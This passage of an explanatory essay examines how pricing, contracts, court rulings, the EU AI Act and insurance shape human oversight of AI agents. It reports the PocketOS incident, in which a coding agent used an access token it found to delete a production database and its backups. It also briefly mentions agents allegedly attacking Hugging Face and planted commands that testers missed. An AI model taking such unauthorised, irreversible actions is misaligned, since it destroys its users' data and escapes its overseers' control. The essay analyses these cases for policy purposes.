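Sellers can protect themselves by capping use or by adding usage charges to the subscription. Atlassian has added usage charges for its Jira Coding Agent, which now draws on credits. Most paid plans include a monthly allowance of credits, and customers pay for anything beyond it.

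Anthropic made auto mode the default for subscribers first, which does not fit the simplest version of this account. If price alone had decided the matter, it would have started with customers who pay by use, because it promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours on large tasks. Longer runs by subscribers are not purely a cost, however, since those who use up their allowance may buy a larger plan.

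Anthropic charged for the automatic reviewer until it made it free for subscribers, a change it planned to extend to Enterprise customers and those who pay by use. The reviewer needs only a little extra computing for each action, but an agent may propose hundreds of actions a day, so the charges could add up. Users could avoid them by bypassing permission checks altogether, which made the least safe mode the cheapest to run. Making the reviewer free removed that reason to bypass it.

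The change also makes human approval relatively more expensive, because a developer's time costs as much as before. Since Anthropic now pays for every check, it has a financial reason to keep the reviewer's running costs low. It could do that by making the software more efficient or by making the review of each action less thorough, and customers can't easily tell which.

### A fee for each result

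Under outcome pricing, the vendor earns a fee only when the agent achieves an agreed result. One example is Fin, a customer-service agent from the company formerly called Intercom. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives its price as $0.99 for each conversation the agent resolves.

Suppose the shop pays the vendor $0.99 for each refund request that the agent settles without a person. The vendor earns $5,940 if the agent settles 60% of the 10,000 requests, and $6,930 if it settles 70%. The vendor earns nothing from the other requests, even when the agent was right to hand them to a clerk, as with a disputed $400 order.

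The next table compares this with Salesforce's prices and with seat pricing, assuming the shop keeps 20 staff at both success rates.

| Price | Vendor's income at 60% | Vendor's income at 70% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per seat | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $0.10 per action | $3,200 | $3,400 | $200 |
| $2 per conversation | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $0.99 per request settled | $5,940 | $6,930 | $990 |
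| $2 per request settled | $12,000 | $14,000 | $2,000 |

The last column shows how much the vendor gains when people handle 1,000 fewer requests. The gain is by far the largest under outcome pricing. The vendor earns the same fee whether it achieves the reduction by building a better agent, which also helps the shop, or by making clerks harder to reach, which doesn't.

The shop and the vendor can have opposing interests in a single case. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and settles 50 requests in an eight-hour day costs $4.80 per request. If the agent settles the request, the shop pays $0.99 plus the risk of a $120 error. Assuming the clerk makes no mistakes, the shop is better off with a handoff whenever the chance of an agent error exceeds (4.80 − 0.99) ÷ 120, or about 3.2%. The vendor earns more if the agent goes ahead, even at a 20% risk, unless the customer comes back to complain.

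A customer who receives a refund they weren't owed will not complain. If the agent wrongly refunds 2% of the 6,000 requests it settles each month, the shop loses $14,400, and the vendor collects about $119 in fees for them. Outcome pricing makes the vendor pay for attempts that visibly fail, but the shop still bears the loss from harmful actions that look like successes.

Buyers still have good reasons to like outcome pricing. Bain describes a company considering a $40,000 agent that might eventually replace an $80,000 sales employee. During the trial, the company has to pay for both, so its costs rise by 50% before it saves anything. If the agent turns out to be poor, a fee that depends on results makes the trial much cheaper.

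That protection can be expensive when the agent is good. At Salesforce's price of $0.10 per action, the shop would pay $3,200 for 6,000 settled requests, or about 53 cents each, including the failed attempts. At $2 per settled request, it would pay nearly four times as much. This comparison slightly overstates the premium, because the $2 also covers database queries that Salesforce otherwise charges for separately.

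### How the definition changes the incentive

Vendors that charge for results differ in what they count as a result, and the definition determines which handoffs to a person cost the vendor money. Chris Donato, president of the customer-service software company Zendesk, told CIO Dive that the company doesn't count a case that a human agent finishes, even if the AI resolves 90% of the problem.

This protects the vendor's customers from paying for half-finished work. But suppose the agent has found the order and checked the photographs, and only needs a clerk to decide whether to give a shopper of ten years' standing the benefit of the doubt. The vendor would lose its whole fee if the agent passed the case to the clerk. The definition therefore penalises vendors for designs in which the agent does most of the work and a person makes the decision.

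Intercom, which makes Fin, ran into this problem and changed what it charges for on March 12, 2026. *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), by its technology chief Darragh Curran, explains that some customers' policies required a person to confirm subscription changes or disputed transactions. Under the old pricing, Intercom earned nothing from those cases, even when the agent had done what the customer wanted. It now also charges $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the customer has designed to end in a handoff.

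If the shop writes a procedure that sends its 500 large refunds a month to clerks, it pays the vendor $495 a month for that oversight, and the vendor no longer loses money by involving a person. According to Intercom, a handoff inside a procedure costs $0.99, while one that follows a general escalation rule for the whole account is free. A shop that only wants large refunds to reach a clerk could therefore save the $495 by using the general rule, though it might lose the preparatory work that the agent does within a procedure.

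The new definition doesn't cover unplanned handoffs. If the agent hands over because it can't answer or because the customer asks for a person, the vendor still normally earns nothing. So the vendor is now indifferent to handoffs that the shop planned, but loses money on unplanned ones.

In sales, Fin's prices reward a handoff much more than a rejection. Sher reports that Fin charges $9.99 when the agent finds that a prospective buyer meets the customer's criteria and passes them on, for example by booking a call with a salesperson, and $0.99 when it turns the prospect away. The vendor therefore earns about ten times as much for sending a doubtful prospect to a salesperson as for rejecting them, while the customer pays for the salesperson's time.

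A resolution is hardest to define when the customer stops replying, because they may have solved the problem, given up or gone to a competitor. Fin charges for the conversation if the agent's last message was an answer, even if the customer left frustrated, but not if it was a clarifying question. Zendesk waits 72 hours, then uses an AI model to evaluate the conversation, and counts the case as resolved only if the model classifies the request as met by the agent.

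Salesforce's equivalent, Help Agent, costs $2 per resolution. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a session counts as resolved if it has at least two turns of messages and the customer's final feedback isn't explicitly negative. If the customer asked for a person, the final feedback must be explicitly positive. Martin asked whether a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor would count as resolved. Prasad Raje, who runs the product, replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer left.

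| | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce Help Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk finishes the case | Free, unless the shop designed the handoff | Free | Free, unless the customer's final feedback is positive |
| The customer leaves after an answer | $0.99 | Counts only if an AI model judges the request resolved | $2, if there were at least two turns |
| Time for the customer to object | Can extend into later billing periods | 72 hours | Two hours by message, ten minutes by phone |

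These differences affect the bill and the success rate the vendor advertises. If a tenth of the shop's 6,000 "settled" requests came from customers who gave up, the shop would pay Fin $594 a month for failures, and the agent's real success rate would be 54% instead of 60%. Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 67% in March 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported the company's figure of 76% in June. Fin counts customers who leave without explanation as resolved, so neither figure measures how many customers got what they needed.

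### Disputes over success and its cause

Since vendors began charging for resolutions, customers have argued about whether a conversation should count as resolved when the person stops replying. In May 2024, a user wrote in the discussion thread for Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* that some of their bot's resolutions came from conversations in which the person "just left" without a solution. At the time, Zendesk could count a conversation as resolved if the person clicked a suggested help article and an AI evaluation found the bot's response relevant. Its current test is whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request, which is a higher standard.

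Fin's billing rules can conflict. Sher writes that a conversation is free if the customer explicitly asks for a human at any point. But Sher also writes, in the same document, that Fin charges for a resolution if the customer asks for a human, the agent first requests more information, and the customer then stops replying. Fin can therefore charge for a conversation in which the customer gave up on reaching a human.

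Vendors offer several safeguards that catch different mistakes. Fin, for example, removes its charge from the shop's bill if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. This should catch many wrong refusals, because a customer owed $80 has a reason to persist. It works less well if the customer opens a new conversation or calls, and it doesn't catch refunds the shop didn't owe.

Quality scoring can catch a failure even if the customer never comes back. Zendesk's model, for example, can reject a case in which the agent politely failed to answer. But it reads only the text of the conversation, so it may approve a friendly exchange that ended in an undeserved refund. Zendesk also supplies both the agent and the model that scores it, and earns more when the scoring is lenient. Even without such a conflict of interest, AI graders greatly overestimated GPT-5.5's success on freelance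 projects, so a buyer has reason to test the scores.

To challenge a bill, the buyer needs to see the cases behind it. Since March 2026, Zendesk has let customers view a list of the resolutions that counted towards their usage. Fin's customers can look up the conversations they paid for, and Salesforce offers full transcripts if a customer disputes a bill. Checking every case would cost more than it could recover, because a clerk who takes two minutes per transcript costs $1 per case and the fee is $0.99. Checking a random 200 of the month's 6,000 cases would cost $200. If 20 of them had failed, the buyer would have good grounds to challenge about a tenth of the bill.

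A successful challenge recovers only the fee, which is $0.99 for a wrong $120 refund. A larger contractual penalty for each error found in the sample would give the vendor more reason to hand doubtful cases to a person, though the vendor would presumably charge more for taking on that risk.

Disputes become harder to settle when the fee depends on the customer's profits. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, has said he wants to charge $2 because an agent earned the customer $20 or $40, not because it completed a call. 董's *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式* summarises a report by the news site The Information in which Benioff describes contracts based on extra sales revenue or on savings from automated customer service. The same article cites the payments company Stripe's warning that sales can rise because of a product change, a marketing campaign or the season. Unless the contract specifies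 how to separate these causes from the agent's work, the customer may refuse to credit the vendor.

The shop could face this problem if the owner persuades the supplier to fix the faulty kettles and refund requests fall from 10,000 a month to 8,000. The shop would then need fewer clerks, and a vendor paid a share of the savings might claim credit for a change its agent didn't cause. The claim would be fair if the agent had found the fault. The shop could estimate the agent's effect by sending a random tenth of requests straight to clerks and comparing the costs, but it would give up some of the savings to do so.

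A fee per resolution has the opposite fault, because it gives the vendor little reason to build an agent that prevents complaints. If the shop solved the underlying problem and received 2,000 fewer requests a month, a vendor whose agent had a 60% success rate would lose $1,188 a month. VerifiedThreat, a cybersecurity firm interviewed by CIO Dive, tries to avoid this by keeping the customer's bill flat and giving credits to customers who fix their security problems. Its monitoring costs fall when they do, so both sides gain.

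### What vendors charge in late 2026

Zendesk has moved furthest from charging per seat. In August 2026, it still described its pricing as primarily seat-based. On November 12, it announced Zendesk Unlimited, a set of plans with unlimited seats. Customers set an "Outcome Budget", and Zendesk charges them for each resolved problem or completed task that qualifies. It checks the quality and completeness of each result.

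Unlimited seats make clerks slightly cheaper for the shop to keep, since an extra clerk no longer adds $100 a month in software fees. But a full-time clerk at $30 an hour costs about $4,800 a month in wages, so the saving will rarely affect whether the shop hires one. The change matters more to the vendor, which no longer earns a fee for each clerk the shop employs.

Zendesk also wants customers to compare the cost of its agents with wages instead of software prices. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports that the company calls an agent a "unit of labor". Compared with $4.80 per request for a clerk, even a fee well above $0.99 could look cheap. Donato expects customers to pay less at first than they did for seats, then more as they automate more of their work.

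Salesforce offers several pricing models at once. It started with $2 per conversation, added a price of $0.10 per action after criticism of the conversation price, and added a price of $2 per resolution in 2026. It also lists per-user plans from $5 to $550 a month. Benioff said in August that he had recently realised how much customers differ in the way they want to pay.

Salesforce has also expanded its outcome pricing through an acquisition. It agreed in June 2026 to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026) and had completed the purchase by September 10, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026). Salesforce now sells agents under some contracts that reward removing the person and others that reward keeping the person's seat.

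Salesforce also has a plan for customers who use another company's agent. 董 describes a service called Claudeforce, which lets Anthropic's Claude work in Salesforce's applications without an employee opening them. Customers reportedly have to upgrade to a more expensive subscription to use it. This would let Salesforce keep earning from its data even if fewer people need its software.

Atlassian still charges for each user but has added usage fees, which customers owe only if they exceed their allowances. It set December 3, 2026 as the start date for most of these fees, including those for AI credits, automation steps and customer requests that an agent resolves without a person.

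A monthly allowance of resolutions can determine which requests go to a person. According to Atlassian's *UBP FAQs*, when a customer's resolutions run out, the agent keeps working by default and the customer pays for the extra resolutions. An administrator can turn this off, and new requests then go to human staff until the next month. A person may therefore handle a simple request on the 28th that the agent would have settled on the 5th. Human checking is most useful for the riskiest cases, but under this limit, whether a person handles a request depends on the date and the budget.

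For coding and other office work, payment by result is newer and less public. 董 reports that in recent months OpenAI has offered some large customers the option to pay only when its AI completes a task. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, promises business customers a credit of up to $10 million if the engineering work it delivers is worth less than they paid. This is more generous than not charging for failed tasks, but harder to enforce, because two engineers may disagree about what a rewritten payment system is worth, especially before anyone knows how many faults it has.

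Most buyers have not signed contracts with the outcome pricing these announcements describe. Tom Coshow, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive that 19% of services buyers use outcome pricing and that 13% of sellers' agreements include it. Gartner expects it to cover less than 25% of technology companies' services contracts through 2031, and Coshow calls the increase "more buzz than reality". His figures cover services in general, and outcome pricing may well be more common for customer-service agents, where a vendor can at least count closed conversations.

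Many other vendors combine a per-user fee with usage charges. Bain studied more than 30 established software companies that were adding generative AI and found that most had chosen some form of mixed pricing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls his company's version "seats plus consumption", and Nordqvist reports that nearly 60% of Microsoft's service software customers buy usage credits.

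At current prices, a vendor that charges for both seats and outcomes still earns much more by replacing the person than by keeping them. One of the shop's clerks settles 1,000 requests a month. If an agent takes over all of that clerk's work, the vendor loses a $100 seat and gains $990 in fees. For the vendor to earn the same either way, the seat would have to cost nearly ten times as much or the fee per request would have to fall to about ten cents.

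Pegasystems, which sells automation software, comes closer to a neutral price. It charges a fixed fee for each completed case, such as an insurance claim, and only slightly more if AI resolves it. The shop would pay almost the same whether the agent or a clerk settled a refund, and the vendor would gain little by keeping a difficult case away from a person. However, the vendor pays for the computing, so it may still prefer a cheaper model that makes more mistakes.

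## Who pays when an agent errs, and what the law asks of overseers

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can strengthen or reverse the incentives that prices create. If the shop's vendor had to repay every wrong $120 refund, a 2% error rate would cost it $2.40 per request, more than twice its $0.99 fee. The vendor would then have its own reason to pay for checks.

A company has reason to pay for checks only up to the share of the loss it bears. A clerk who catches 80% of the shop's errors prevents $1.92 of loss with each $1 check. If the shop bore only half the loss, each check would save it 96 cents, and the shop would drop the checks even though they prevent more harm than they cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When an agent errs, several companies may each have been able to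 prevent the loss.

### What contracts assign to each party

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how the agent, a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem in a test environment. While looking for a way around it, the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to delete a volume in the company's cloud storage, which also deleted the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no human confirmation.

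Anthropic could have trained the model to stop when it hit the credential problem. Cursor could have required approval for the deletion, the cloud provider could have asked for a second confirmation, and PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but these didn't limit what the token could do. The cheapest fix would probably have been a token without permission to delete production data.

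Standard contracts leave most of such a loss with the deploying company or its customers.

| Party | What it controls | What its contracts usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and default behaviour | Cap its liability, often at a year's fees |
| Product vendor | Tools, instructions and approval steps | Cap its liability, and sometimes waive the fee for failed work |
| Deploying company | Access, spending limits and staffing | Make it responsible for how it uses the agent |
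| User | The request and any approvals | Leave a consumer with the loss, while an employee's company usually pays |

OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users capped its liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. But model developers commonly promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. Among banks, JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

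A cap on liability matters even if the vendor accepts responsibility for every mistake. The shop pays its vendor $5,940 a month, or $71,280 a year, for 6,000 settled requests a month. Wrong refunds on those requests cost $172,800 a year. If the cap were one year's fees, the shop would still bear more than $100,000 of that.

Contracts can also require better records of what a person approved. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent accepted before a purchase and halts riskier choices until a person approves them. Someone who approves a $3,000 holiday budget may not have agreed to a non-refundable hotel. Such a record makes it easier to tell whether the user or the agent made the expensive choice.

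### What courts have decided

A company's contract with its vendor doesn't bind a customer who never signed it. The early case on what a company owes such a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt to book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The same answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, and Air Canada refused the refund.

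Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, so Air Canada had to take reasonable care that the chatbot's answers were accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

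The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but lost that argument because it never produced them, so a company with a clear disclaimer might do better.

Such cases also give companies little incentive to check their chatbots if few people sue. If one in ten passengers in Moffatt's position claimed and won the same amount, the airline would pay about C$81 per misled passenger, compared with damages of C$651 each. It would underinvest in checking the chatbot unless it also feared losing customers.

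On June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich similarly held Google liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users could check the sources. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) states the general principle that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it. If companies could escape liability by blaming the AI, they would have a reason to replace careful employees with error-prone software.

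*Moffatt* and the Google case both concern statements. The leading American decision about an agent's actions is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided on August 4, 2026 (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won an order barring the agent from its website.

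The appeals court vacated that order. It reasoned that the agent is a tool, not a person, and that the user accesses Amazon through a browser on the user's own computer, so Perplexity probably wasn't the one that "accessed" Amazon's computers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. The court didn't decide who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing, or whether a developer with more control over its agent could be responsible for the access. The ruling gives developers some legal reason to run agents on the user's machine and have the user start each task.

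A vendor can still be responsible in other ways. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the maker of hiring software, because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. The court did not decide whether the software discriminated.

In newer cases, the victim has no contract with anyone in the chain. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over 700 agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that hacking laws fit such cases poorly, partly because they require a person to access a computer intentionally. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* contrasts this with consumer protection law, under which Federal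 Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson wants to treat agents as tools of the companies behind them. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", so companies may need to record who authorised a task and with what permissions. Brinsa notes that Ferguson's remarks are not law.

### Whether a check counts as reasonable care

In most negligence cases, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. This is almost the same as the earlier rule for when checking is worth its cost, except that Hand's formula counts everyone's losses and has no separate term for the catch rate.

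By that reasoning, a shop would look careless if it declined a 2-cent automatic reviewer with an 89% catch rate, which prevents about $2.14 of loss per request, but not if it declined a $1 check by a clerk who catches 13.6%, which prevents only 33 cents. But courts rarely make this calculation so explicitly, and they also consider what similar companies do. A company may therefore keep an approval step that catches little because it looks careful in court.

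Negligence also leaves the victim to bear the loss when a careful company's agent does damage. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of agents harming third parties. Strict liability makes the company pay however careful it was, so the company gains nothing from a check that only looks good and has a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require.

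### Software under the EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends a form of strict liability to software. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, such as when the maker withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.

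One of the directive's recitals, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book. A company that sells an agent under its own brand can be liable even if another company trained the model.

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. ActuIA says that money an agent loses is not covered. The shop therefore can't use the directive to recover a refund the agent issued wrongly, nor can a customer use it to claim a refund the agent wrongly denied. A developer can't claim for a lost folder of work either, but someone whose defective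 agent deletes their family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them.

The effect of an approval step on these claims depends on who approved the action. If the injured person carelessly approved it, a court may reduce the compensation. But if a defective agent proposes the wrong dose for a patient and a nurse approves it, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount, although it may be able to recover some from the nurse's employer. A contract can't remove the injured person's rights. Makers of agents that could hurt people therefore have reason to care whether approvers catch mistakes.

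For other losses, people in the EU depend mostly on contracts and national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that centrist parties are divided over bringing such rules back.

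### Article 14 and the permission prompt

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes oversight duties that apply before any harm occurs. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and grading students. The shop's refund agent and most coding agents fall outside this category, so the duty doesn't usually apply to them.

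The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. That year, the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Suppose an employer uses an agent to reject job applicants, and a staff member must confirm each rejection. The table compares what Article 14 requires, where appropriate and proportionate, with what an ordinary permission prompt provides.

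| The overseer must be able to | What a prompt provides |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Little, without training and a view of many cases together |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing, unless the employer adds a warning or training |
| Interpret the output correctly | Enough only if it shows the evidence behind the rejection |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to refuse, but not to undo earlier approvals |
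| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop | A pause on one case, while the agent may continue with others |

Merely clicking to confirm each decision would probably not meet the standard. An employee who confirms 400 rejections a day at three seconds each spends 20 minutes on them and can't have understood many. Article 26 also requires the employer to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A confirmation prompt could be part of a compliant design if it showed the applicant's file, the reviewer had time to read it, and a separate control could stop the agent.

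A human-on-the-loop design can comply with Article 14, which does not generally require a person to approve every action. It may be enough for a person to watch the agent and be able to override or stop it. An automatic reviewer can't replace that person, because the act requires oversight by natural persons. The strictest rule is for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

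The act sets no minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can do it at each decision. They add that the burden falls almost entirely on users, who must pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. Given how few planted commands Anthropic's testers caught, an employer could satisfy most of the list and still have almost no effective oversight.

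### When the overseer takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas these people absorb blame and so protect the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and received much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, whose planes had mostly been flown by automation throughout their careers, suddenly had to fly by hand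 with unreliable readings.

A permission prompt can put a clerk or developer in the same position. The log records who clicked "approve" and when, but not that it was their fortieth prompt that hour or that the effects of the command were unclear from its text. The employer will normally pay any damages, but the employee may lose their job.

A contract could make this arrangement profitable for the vendor. Suppose the vendor promised to repay every wrong refund unless a shop clerk had approved it. Without a clerk, errors would cost the vendor $2.40 per request. If a clerk checked each request and caught 13.6% of the errors, the vendor would pay nothing, while the shop would pay $1 for the check and lose $2.07 to missed errors. The vendor would therefore prefer to have the clerk, even though the combined cost would rise from $2.40 to $3.07 per request.

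Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules can have this effect on a larger scale. Green reviewed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People mostly couldn't perform the oversight the policies expected of them. The policies therefore made it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials could point to the human who would supposedly catch the errors. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff.

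Rather than simply remove the person, Green would require a government agency to first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. For an AI agent, a test with planted errors could supply part of the evidence. This standard is sensible for hiring or welfare decisions but would be excessive for an agent that renames files.

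Supporters of human oversight can reply that a named person preserves accountability even if they catch few errors. An applicant rejected by an agent needs someone who can explain and reverse the decision. Without a named person, the developer, vendor and employer can blame one another, as the companies in the PocketOS case could have done. A person who expects to answer for a decision may also take more care.

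A named person should be responsible for an agent's errors, but the reviewer at the prompt is often the wrong one. The manager who gave the agent its tools, chose its limits and decided how many cases each reviewer handles had far more control over the result. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a better model, although the code covers developers of the most capable AI models, not companies that deploy agents. The code requires these developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also requires them to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, none of which a refund clerk with two minutes per case has.

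### What insurers exclude and offer

A company that can't pass a loss to its vendor may try to insure it. Many ordinary policies don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and customers unsure what they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability insurance that exclude harm arising from generative AI. General liability policies mostly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so even without these clauses they would rarely have paid for a wrong refund.

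Some insurers have sought broader exclusions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities linked to AI, including agents and chatbots. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, so it could exclude a claim against an accountant who had used an agent for part of the work.

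Insurers fear many simultaneous losses more than a single large one. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an agent failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. A faulty update to a widely used model could cause such a failure. A human reviewer at each company would make the losses less correlated, provided the reviewers caught the fault independently.

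Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy underwritten at Lloyd's of London that pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, in which case the policy could pay. It would not cover errors at the shop's usual 2% rate, because the shop and insurer already expect them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a standard and audits for agents. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced insurance based on that standard in February 2026.

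This kind of insurance depends on measuring how an agent performs, so it could give companies a financial reason to run the audits they often skip. But insurance also weakens the incentive to check, because the insurer bears part of the loss. Insurers can respond by setting a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer still pays, or by requiring spending limits and approval steps. With a $10,000 deductible, the shop would recover $40,000 of the $50,000 wholesale mistake but still pay for every $120 error, so it would have as much reason to check ordinary refunds as before.

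### Microsoft's draft code for models

Legal duties to override or stop an agent have little effect if the agent works around the person's decision. Microsoft addressed this in September 2026 in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) in THE Journal. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than break the rules to complete it.

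Under such a code, the agent at PocketOS should have reported the credential problem and stopped. Training a model to behave this way may be more dependable than adding safety rules to one project, but it is less certain than withholding the token. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code is voluntary, so a customer who suffers a loss can't rely on it unless Microsoft writes the promise into a contract.

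Following the code could cost a vendor money under outcome pricing, because the vendor earns nothing if its agent stops at a rule and leaves the task unfinished. If the agent breaks the rule and finishes, the vendor earns the fee unless somebody notices. A vendor that had to pay for damage caused by such violations would have a stronger reason to accept the failed task.

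## Whether the market favours autonomy too much

The market favours autonomy too much only if companies choose more of it than is best once everyone's gains and losses are counted. A company that removes approval steps because they cost more than they save is making a sensible choice, and everyone else may gain from it too.

Economists call it a market failure when the market favours autonomy too much. This requires some cost or benefit that the company leaves out of its decision. For example, a shop that bears only half the loss from wrong refunds may drop human checks that prevent more harm than they cost.

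Lost jobs alone don't prove a market failure. If a clerk loses $100 in wages and the business owner saves $100, money has moved from one person to another. That may be unfair, and voters may want to reverse it, but it doesn't show that the economy produces less than it could.

Some critics think companies check their agents too little, while others think companies replace too many workers. These complaints need separate evidence, because a shop that cuts its clerks from ten to two may still have a person approve every refund.

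### The gap between doing and checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies will check too little. In their model, more computing power makes it cheaper for an agent to do a task, but checking the result still takes an experienced person's time. The cost of having an agent do a task is

i ÷ K

where i ranks tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest) and K is computing power. The cost of checking the result is

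w × t ÷ S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time before anyone learns whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. A company automates a task if the agent costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than B, its budget for checking that task. These two conditions divide all work into four zones, shown here with examples from the online shop.

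| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone: small refunds | Runaway risk zone: a pricing plan whose effects take a year to appear |
| Person is cheaper than an agent | Human artisan zone: repairing a kettle | Pure tacit zone: choosing a business partner |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from the right column to the left. With a wage of $30 an hour, experience of 10 and a budget of $20, the shop can afford to check work whose outcome appears within about seven hours. Work whose outcome takes 100 hours to appear costs $300 to check, however good the agent becomes.

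The model's measure of the resulting harm is

(1 − τ) × (1 − v) × A

where A is the amount of work agents do, v is the share that people can check, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions. If agents do 10,000 tasks, people can check 6,000 and τ is 95%, about 200 tasks go wrong unnoticed. If agents then do 20,000 tasks and people can still check only 6,000, the number rises to 700.

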